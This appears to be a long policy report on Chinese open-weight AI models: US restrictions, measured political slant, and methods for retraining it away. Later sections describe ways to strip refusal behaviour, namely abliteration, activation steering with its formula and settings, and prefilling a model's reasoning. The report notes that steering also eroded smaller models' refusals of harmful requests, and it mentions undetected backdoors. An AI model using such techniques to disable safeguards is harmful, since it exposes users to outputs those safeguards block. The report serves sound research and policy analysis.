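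NIST cannot make its standards binding, but other institutions can. Its guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information began as voluntary advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. The former official hopes cloud companies and large buyers will adopt standards for AI models in the same way, and that federal purchasing rules will follow. For now, Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves the assessment to the customer.

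Once test results were available, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting particular models. The former official offers two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well the software performed, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In 2025 it restricted connected vehicles, a whole category of technology, from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The official would use test results to decide which models, developers and uses a similar rule for AI should cover.

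The Kaspersky precedent does not fit well with a standard that a model from any country could meet. If Chinese jurisdiction is enough to bar Moonshot, K3's test results make no difference. If admission depends on a model's behaviour, the government should admit a Chinese model that passes. The official can support both approaches fairly easily while every Chinese model seems certain to fail, but would have to choose between them if one passed.

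### Which uses would stay closed

Fedasiuk proposes lighter rules. He would set minimum security scores for any model that American cloud companies distribute, which he expects would exclude many Chinese models, and he would require AI services to disclose where they process users' data. He would be stricter with federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information, barring them from using any model that processes data on servers in, or accessible to, a hostile country.

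Fedasiuk and the House committees still disagree sharply. If a defence contractor ran Qwen on its own machines in Virginia, Fedasiuk's rule about servers would allow it because no data would go to China, but the committees would prohibit it because Alibaba made the model. He mainly wants to prevent spying, while the committees also worry about what the maker may have trained into the weights. Even a rule limited to defence work might miss some of that risk because, as the Just Security article points out, code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

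Either rule requires people to know which models they are using. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials". The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a product's components. For AI, it would identify the model behind a product's brand name and, ideally, any models it was derived from. A hospital could then find out that the transcription tool it is buying runs on a fine-tuned copy of Qwen.

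An inventory would help most with the problem the chairmen stress, which is that models spread under new names. But it depends on each seller knowing and disclosing what it used, and it identifies a model's origin without showing how the model behaves. It would also need a rule on whether to list DeepSeek when an American company trains its own model partly on DeepSeek's answers, a practice called distillation.

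### Building a substitute

If a model is banned or fails a test, its users still need another one. The committees propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared facilities for evaluation, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and federal purchasing to guarantee demand. Uren likes this recommendation best. He thinks that holding back Chinese developers has not worked as hoped and that American firms will keep turning to China until they have a good domestic alternative. Support for competing is bipartisan. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the Select Committee, told Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the United States had to lead on open source.

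Lawful access to frontier models would in effect give American open developers permission to distil from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uren expects both companies to hate it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a bargain instead. The leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return for that protection, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The think tank argues that developers avoid American open models partly because releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around them. The models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and the think tank accepts that few would qualify.

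The researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar case earlier with the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, which he launched in 2025. It calls for American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips to build such models. Most American makers also withhold their training data, so a government that replaces Kimi with Ergo changes whom it trusts but cannot verify much more. A truly open model, published with its data and training code, would let outsiders worried about hidden faults look for the causes of a slant as well as its symptoms.

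Evidence of how far American open models have to catch up is limited. Rogin and Frankel report that Kimi K3, when it came out, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about a dozen benchmarks, three points behind the best closed American model. The previous leader among open models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, had 51, which implies that every American open model was at least six points behind K3. In November, Uren still judged American open models weaker but gave no measurement. He and the committees were writing before Amazon released Ergo.

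A six-point gap could make an American model unsuitable as a counterweight but still usable as a fallback. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models win today largely on price, so an American model with an equal score could still lose customers. Only American buyers would consider an American model home-built.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters of these policies disagree about facts as well as about how to weigh security against cost. The table shows which policy each answer to the disputed factual questions would favour. In it, "reliance" means using Chinese models as they are or after retraining.

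| Question of fact | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can users remove the maker's political slant by retraining? | Reliance, even for some work on China | Replacement for work on China |
| Can an audit reliably find a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows? | Limits based on tests | Exclusion from the most sensitive uses |
| Does Beijing's legal power over the makers actually change what they train into the weights? | Exclusion by country of origin | Limits based on behaviour |
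| Can an organisation replace a model quickly and cheaply once it is in use? | Reliance until a problem appears | Early exclusion |
| Are American open models, or those of other trusted suppliers, good enough for the job at a similar price? | Replacement | Reliance, or a closed service |
| Would an old copy still do the job if Beijing restricted later releases? | Reliance | Replacement before that happens |

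## How much of the maker's politics is in the weights

A Chinese chatbot can acquire political slant from the text its maker trained it on, from later training on approved answers, and from filters in the maker's app or API. Someone who downloads the weights gets any slant from both stages of training but not the filters.

### What survives a download

If state media wrote much of the Chinese-language text about the Communist Party in a model's training data, the model will give official phrasing a higher probability, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Text missing from the training data also affects the model. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of online censorship have left information about protests largely absent from Chinese digital text, so models trained on it have gaps in their knowledge.

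Chinese law also gives the maker a reason to choose its later training examples with the Party in mind. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes the approval process. Before launching a public service, a company must submit 2,000 test questions covering several kinds of risk, including violations of "core socialist values". The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set. A company could pass the political part by making its model refuse anything that looks sensitive, but the limit on needless refusals gives it a reason to train approved answers instead.

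Companies add filters because training alone is not reliable enough to satisfy the regulator. In March 2025, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and intercepted the traffic between each service and the browser. They found that the services blocked users' questions, web searches and finished answers through filters separate from the models. In some cases the service withdrew an answer after nearly all of it had reached the user's machine.

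Someone who downloads the weights avoids these filters, unless a hosting company adds its own, but the effects of both kinds of training remain in the weights. CEIAS cites the study R1dacted, which ran DeepSeek-R1's weights locally and still found censorship.

How a researcher reached the model therefore matters. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Four requests returned an error message and eight returned a blank response, together 1.9% of the total. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and for another 72 topics (about 11%) the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 control topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

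The error messages almost certainly came from a filter. The source of the 72 dropped subjects is less clear, because DeepSeek has not said whether anything on its servers acts between the reasoning and the answer. Counting shared words is also a crude test of slant, because an answer can repeat every word of the question and still give the official line. The true share of slanted answers could therefore be well above 11%.

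### Counting refusals and counting slant

Researchers often distinguish slant from general caution by writing pairs of questions that differ only in the sensitive subject. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, matched questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with questions about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot students in 1970, and matched Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A model that avoids only the Chinese question in a pair is treating China differently, while avoiding both shows general caution. Most researchers also ask in more than one language.

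Someone then has to score the answers. Refusals are fairly easy to count because they are short and use stock phrases. Slant is harder to score because it takes judgement, and even trained people disagree about it. In Frank's study, two human raters agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals but only weakly on which were evasive. Researchers with thousands of answers usually have another AI model score them, but Frank found that such models reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did. These scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how slanted any one model is.

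A tester also needs to score refusals and slanted answers separately. Suppose a tester asks two versions of a model the same 100 questions about Chinese politics.

| Illustrative result | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 30 | 0 |
| Answers with the maker's line | 20 | 60 |
| Answers without slant | 50 | 40 |

Users get fewer straight answers from the newer version than from the older one, and they lose the warning that a refusal gives. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this and report that censorship had vanished. Slanted answers rise from 20% to 60% of all questions, but from 29% to 60% of the questions answered, because the older version answered only 70 of the 100. Some of any rise may also come from the newer version attempting hard questions that the older one declined.

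Frank found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen family. He asked each of nine small open-weight models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge rated every answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points). Qwen2.5, from September 2024, refused one question and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3, from April 2025, refused four and averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5.00. On the matched questions about Western history, all nine models scored about 1.

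He concludes that slanted answers are now the main form of control, and they were far more common than refusals across his nine models. The evidence for a steady shift within Qwen is weaker. Refusals went from one to four to none, a small change on 16 questions, and slant was already close to the top of the scale in 2024. The AI judge also classed two answers from one of the Qwen3.5 models as rather like refusals. But the evidence for a high level of slant does not come from the AI judge alone. When people reviewed answers in Chinese from four of the models, they classed 94% of Qwen2.5's and 78% of a small DeepSeek model's as propaganda.

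Better evidence for the shift comes from models that interpret images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (August 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues reported 21,708 trials on nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models images on ten sensitive topics, such as Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests. Two AI judges scored every answer separately for refusal and slant, and three human experts who checked a sample of 200 mostly agreed with them. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while slant rose. The generations also differ in size and design, so politics may not explain all of the change.

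The experiments by Frank and by Yang and colleagues are especially useful to anyone considering downloading a model, because both teams tested published weights rather than a Chinese company's chat service.

### How Chinese models compare with others

The most prominent official figures come from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The political test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, a technology news site. The ratio alone does not show how often a user would meet such a narrative, which could be rare even in DeepSeek's answers.

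For its later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked a larger set of questions in four languages and calculated the average percentage of the Party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The figure was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The figure in Chinese matched that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because the percentages count talking points, the 26% does not mean that a quarter of Kimi's answers in Chinese were slanted. The results also aren't comparable with those from September, because CAISI had changed the questions.

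CAISI's more recent headline findings would not help an editor judge how the tested models write about Xinjiang. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in capability. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that American AI "dominates", so academic work on the same question is useful. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that its censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot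 32%, and ChatGLM, an ancestor of today's GLM, 10%. The five non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese models Baichuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only about 8% of the time, no more often than the non-Chinese models. A buyer who knows only that a model is Chinese cannot tell whether it will refuse, mislead or answer properly.

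Frank's results vary just as much. Z.ai's GLM-4 accurately answered 88% of the Chinese-language questions that people reviewed, and they classed none of its answers as propaganda. His work also shows how easily a small test can mislead. In a quick screen with eight questions per model, Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones. With 32 questions, the gap fell to 9 points. DeepSeek V3's fell from 75 points to slightly below zero.

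### Slant on subjects outside China

For a foreign ministry or a newspaper, a model's slant on the rest of the world may matter more than its slant on Tiananmen. In April 2026, CEIAS tested for this by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from cuisine and geography to elections and human rights. It asked them through OpenRouter, first in English and then in Mandarin. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much material about China had replaced material about the country in the question. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

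| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order had one sentence on Australia, then turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. The slant depended more on the topic than on the country, and a country's friendliness to China made no difference. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects got normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. On Taiwan, 81% of answers were heavily slanted, and Qwen's answer to a question about the island's national cuisine began with an assertion that Taiwan belongs to China.

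These numbers show what an OpenRouter customer might receive. They do not prove what is in the weights, because OpenRouter passes requests to different hosts, which can add their own hidden instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once and relied on an AI judge. It calls for further tests on locally run models.

Qwen does much better in CEIAS's test than in Frank's, although both used Qwen3.5 models, most likely because the tests measured different things. Frank asked about subjects the Party itself finds sensitive, while CEIAS asked mostly about other countries and counted only answers that digressed to China. On Taiwan, where the two approaches overlap, Qwen failed 97.5% of CEIAS's questions. Alibaba's slant may therefore cover fewer subjects than Moonshot's but be just as strong on those it covers, though the models Frank tested were much smaller.

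European testers have found slant in DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the massacre at Bucha. The answer was vague about the atrocities and added, unprompted, that China had always supported peace and dialogue. Policy Genome, a non-profit, put seven questions about the war to six models. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and nobody has shown whether a Chinese company intended that result or the model reproduced claims from Russian-language websites.

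Models usually show more slant in Chinese than in English. The exception is *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, in which Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in English and in traditional Chinese characters. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, Qwen 2.5 passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. Ko suggests that the makers intentionally tuned their models to spread Beijing's narrative among English speakers.

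That is a lot to infer from ten questions, particularly when two of the three gaps amount to a single answer. A more ordinary explanation is the script Ko chose. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong write in traditional characters, so a question in that script may draw on text that Beijing has influenced less. Ko also marked strictly. He automatically failed any answer containing phrases such as "One China principle", even if it was only describing Beijing's position, and to pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. He is a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring himself. His results are good evidence that Chinese models rarely endorse Taipei's view, but they only weakly support the idea of a plan aimed at English speakers.

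### Chinese state media in American models

Replacing Chinese companies' models would not remove slant that comes from other sources. The main evidence that such sources exist is a set of six studies published in *Nature* in May 2026. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a government that controls its press can influence AI models that other people build.

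They began with CulturaX, a large public collection of web text that developers use for training. They searched it for passages that closely matched articles scripted by the Chinese state or taken from the Party's study app, and found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language text. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the proportion was far higher. It reached 24% for those with keywords about the Party's plenary meetings, according to the team's *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

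OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed these phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web phrases. This suggests that the models had trained on the state media text or copies of it.

Researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Meta's Llama 2, which had little or no Chinese state media in its original training data, on 6,400 state-media documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after training on 64,000 documents, the model called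 China a democracy and used the Party's own term, "people's democracy", whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Some of the effect carried over into other languages.

The researchers asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, these figures would be about 50%. Human raters who did not know which answer was which saw the same pattern. Across 37 countries, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language when the country's press was less free.

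Waight and colleagues do not show that American models are as slanted as Chinese ones. The 88% figure means the Chinese answer was usually friendlier than the English one, perhaps only slightly, and both could still be critical. The researchers say their comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation. But the Llama experiment shows that state media in the training text is enough to produce slant, even if Beijing never instructs the company building the model. State media in the training text could also explain part of the gap between Kimi's Chinese and English answers.

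American models can also refuse on political grounds. Osmonbekov reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those concerning five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so such caution is avoidable.

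Slant is still generally greater in Chinese models. Yang and colleagues found that it appeared 1.6 to 3.2 times as often in Chinese image models as in the other two, depending on the judge. In Frank's larger screen, nearly every Western model treated Chinese and Western subjects alike. Amazon's Nova was the exception, with a gap of 38 percentage points. A ministry that switches from Kimi to an American model will probably get less slant, but it should test the replacement too.

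### Deliberate or inherited

The companies' motives are disputed partly because the two kinds of training can produce identical sentences. Several findings suggest deliberate training on approved answers. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and foreign models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, and that a model's origin made more difference than the language of the question. If training text explained the whole gap, language should have mattered more. They say their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

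Frank tested GLM-Z1, another of Z.ai's models, which answered detailed questions about Tiananmen accurately in English but then refused to discuss it in Chinese. A lack of information in the weights cannot explain that. CEIAS reports that when researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to reveal its guidelines, the model produced a rule to keep answers about China positive and a rule to be neutral about Belgium and Kenya. That looks like deliberate policy, although a model can also invent plausible guidelines when asked for them.

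But Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of slant in every model, including the French and American ones. If a model slanted 10% of its answers in English, tripled odds would make it 25% in Chinese. Because the effect appears in all of the models, it probably comes from the text they learned from. The most likely explanation is that shared training text gives most models some slant in Chinese, and Chinese makers add more on the subjects their government cares about.

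Whether slant is inherited or deliberate matters to a buyer because inherited slant may turn up in any replacement trained on the same web pages, while a maker can widen or narrow deliberate slant with its next release. The difference may also affect how easily retraining can remove the slant.

Researchers could separate the causes of a model's political slant by asking the same questions of three versions: the base model, before it is trained on approved answers; the finished weights, run on a machine the researchers control; and the maker's own service. Slant in the base model would come from the training text, any increase in the finished weights from the later training, and anything found only in the service from filters or hidden instructions. If a maker does not publish its base model, outsiders cannot fully separate the effects of the training text from those of the later training.

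To settle which subjects and languages are affected, testers would need questions about China's internal politics, its territorial disputes, other countries' affairs and Chinese business, each with a matched control. They would need to ask every question several times, in simplified and traditional Chinese and in languages such as Russian and Hindi. People from more than one country would then need to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

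The test would also have to resemble the work. A newspaper checking Chinese customs records will mostly give the model documents to summarise, whereas nearly all of these studies asked models to answer from memory. Yang and colleagues come closest, because some of their models were given a picture. Slant was most common, at 36.5% of answers, when the model had only a name. A model may therefore slant its answers less when it is given the evidence, but describing a photograph is very different from deciding which of 10,000 shipments to mention. The newspaper could test this by planting known shipments from Xinjiang and from an uncontroversial province in the same records, then counting how many of each the model leaves out.

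## Whether retraining removes the political slant

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can try to train or edit away the slant that the maker's training left in them. Several methods get a model to answer most of the questions it used to decline, but it is harder to tell whether the answers are any good.

Asked about the crackdown in Beijing in June 1989, a retrained model might answer but name the wrong people. It might also get every fact right but spend four sentences on public order and one on the dead. A tester therefore has to check separately whether the model answers, whether the answer is true and whether its framing is balanced. Researchers have thoroughly measured whether models answer and have measured truth fairly well, but they have hardly measured balance.

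### Training on factual answers

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on good answers to the questions it dodges. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and published the result as R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on them. Fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities because it can alter weights they also depend on, but the paper reports that R1 1776 kept R1's performance on reasoning benchmarks.

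Naseh and colleagues also tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 had skipped its usual written reasoning and given a stock answer favourable to China on 97.3% of these prompts, and had refused the rest. R1 1776 did neither on any of them. The topics came largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, not from Perplexity's list, so the result suggests that the retraining also changed how the model answers questions beyond the exact ones Perplexity used.

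Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer without retraining it. They started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and R1 then answered 97.86% of the prompts. When GPT-4.1 compared these answers with R1 1776's, it judged the original R1 more accurate 58% of the time. OpenAI's o3 preferred the original 62.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 marked down one of R1 1776's answers for calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy.

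These judges were AI models, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's work with their own method. But the comparison still shows why a censorship rate of zero is not enough for a newspaper. R1 1776 answered every question, and some of what it said about real people was apparently wrong.

### Removing the signal for refusal

Other methods directly alter the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of thousands of these numbers, and researchers can look for a pattern in them that accompanies refusal. They run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average the numbers for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get the pattern, which is called a direction.

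Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a refusal and (1, 1) before an answer. The difference is (2, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first number. A developer can permanently edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce anything along that direction, which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). Developers call this abliteration. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts a chosen amount along that direction while the model runs, which might turn (3, 1) into (2.5, 1). Whoever runs the model can adjust the amount or switch the steering off.

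García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used steering on three of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models. They took five answers to each prompt and had another AI model judge whether each was a refusal. The judge looked for changes of subject, omissions and official narratives as well as plain refusals, so the resulting rates also cover many slanted answers. To find the direction, the researchers gave more weight to clear cases and played down numbers that vary a lot among ordinary prompts. At each chosen layer they then replaced the signal *h* with

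*h* + *α* × *s* × *v*

where *v* is the direction, *s* adjusts for the scale of that layer and *α* sets the strength. In the best version for the 80-billion-weight model, *α* was −0.15 at 16 layers. The table shows how often each model refused 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that it ought to refuse.

| Model | Political refusals, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
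|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, with written reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, without | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues think a refusal rate of 30% to 40% is reasonable because some of the 340 prompts ask for help with things like incitement, so they consider the 80B model's political refusals fully removed. The same change weakened the smaller models' safeguards. The researchers attribute this to small models representing political and safety refusals together, whereas a large model represents them separately. The 80B model's score on an engineering exam fell from 76.88% to 67.70%, although its results in school mathematics and programming barely changed.

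The method also depended heavily on how the direction was calculated. With the same training prompts, a simpler calculation left the 80B model refusing 58.82% of the political questions. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the model's refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general questions. Because steering can increase refusals as well as reduce them, anyone who uses a steered model from a third party has to trust that party too.

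The researchers measured whether the model answered but did not check whether its answers were correct. They also point out that steering cannot supply information the model never learned. If the maker filtered reports of a local protest out of the training data, the model still won't know about the protest after the refusal signal is adjusted.

### Recovering what a model withholds

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, checked whether models' answers were true. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They took ten answers to each question and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash count the facts each answer stated or contradicted. Two Qwen3 models often denied or omitted these facts but sometimes stated them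 correctly, so the information was in their weights.

For honesty training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations in which an assistant answers honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admits to having deceived someone earlier. None of the conversations concerned Chinese politics, so the training could not have taught the models the missing facts. Other methods needed no training. In these, they put 16 truthful answers to general questions into the prompt, or gave the model an unfinished script in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply.

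The table gives the average share of listed facts in an answer and the share of answers that contradicted at least one of them.

| Treatment | Qwen3-32B: facts stated | Answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated | Answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Steering towards honesty | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
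| Honesty training | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Unfinished script | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

Removing the refusal direction from the 8B model cut its refusal rate from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of its answers containing a falsehood rose by 12 percentage points. The model produced more true statements as well as more false ones.

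Honesty training did far better on that model, raising the share of facts it got right from 26% to 73%, pooled over ten attempts at each question. The same training helped the 32B model much less, and no treatment brought either model close to GPT-4.1-mini's rate of falsehoods. A buyer can't assume that a method that works on one Qwen model will work as well on another.

The prompting methods also worked on much larger models. With the unfinished script, DeepSeek's R1-0528 stated 61.8% of the facts, up from 14.8%, and the share of its answers containing a falsehood fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B improved less. With truthful examples in the prompt, its share of answers containing a falsehood fell only from 43.8% to 31%.

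Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-32B often got wrong, so the starting rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. GPT-4.1-mini produced the list of facts and Gemini checked it, so the comparison model was partly marked against its own answers. This hardly matters for whether soldiers fired on protesters, but it matters more for contested questions, such as what motivated a policy.

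An organisation that already runs such a model could have the model check its own answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and wrongly flagged only 8% of the truthful ones. A newspaper could run that check on every summary at little cost, but it would still miss about one untruthful answer in five, and nobody has shown that it catches omissions from customs records.

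Neither García-Ferrero's team nor Casademunt's measured how balanced the models' answers were. García-Ferrero and colleagues publish examples in which a steered model sets out several views of a dispute, but examples can't show how often that happens. American models may also be unreliable for assessing balance in Chinese, because Waight and colleagues found that several of them describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen on such a model's Chinese answers might replace a strong slant with a milder one and believe the slant was gone.

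### Distilling into a new model

A developer can also avoid running the Chinese weights by using the Chinese model to teach a model from elsewhere, hoping that the student learns its skills but not its politics. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models for businesses, tested this in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, explained the method on the forum Hacker News, under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

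CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the student. The student attempted a finance problem, and the system found the first mistake in its reasoning and inserted a hint from DeepSeek there. The student continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own corrected work. DeepSeek supplied hints rather than whole answers, and none of the training material dealt with subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

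CTGT then asked the models 152 matched pairs of questions, such as one on the Great Leap Forward and one on the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On what Gorlla calls the core political set, DeepSeek scored 45.45 points worse on Chinese subjects than on the matching ones. He writes that every student stayed within one point of the model it started from. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* attributes to CTGT a gap of 0.43 points for the original gpt-oss and −1.39 for the student DeepSeek taught. This 1.8-point change is slightly larger than Gorlla says, but it is in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's slant.

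CTGT started with an American model that had almost no gap and found that finance lessons from DeepSeek didn't create one. This result supports a narrower conclusion than some of the coverage suggested. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) presented the test as evidence about removing censorship, but CTGT did not remove any from a Chinese model. Albergotti does note that the test covered only one pair of models and left unexplained why the censorship failed to carry over.

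CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, which Gorlla told Albergotti are "stuck in paralysis" over models with Chinese ancestry. Evidence that distillation is safe could help its business, though CTGT says none of the distilled models it ships uses a Chinese model. However, the company published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so a sceptic can repeat the test.

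### What 152 pairs can establish

The number of pairs limits how small a change CTGT could have detected. Its public summary doesn't include how much the student's change varied from pair to pair, so suppose the standard deviation was 20 points. The standard error of the average is then 20 ÷ √152, or about 1.6 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points. The test would easily have detected a student that had picked up half of DeepSeek's slant, a shift of about 23 points, but it could have missed one that had picked up a twentieth, a shift of 2.3 points. If the core political set contained fewer than 152 pairs, the margin is wider.

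A slant that affects only a few subjects can also be hard to see in an average. If the student had become 40 points worse on five of the 152 pairs and stayed the same on the rest, the average would have moved by only 1.3 points.

Counting bad answers has a similar limit. Suppose a tester found no slanted answers among 152 sensitive questions. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (roughly 3 ÷ 152). A ministry that put 10,000 such questions to the model could then get up to about 200 slanted answers. Using four judges doesn't increase the sample size to 608, because they all score the same answers.

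More pairs would narrow these margins but would not show whether the result holds for other teachers, students or kinds of training, because CTGT tested only one combination of these.

### Whether a shared starting model explains the difference

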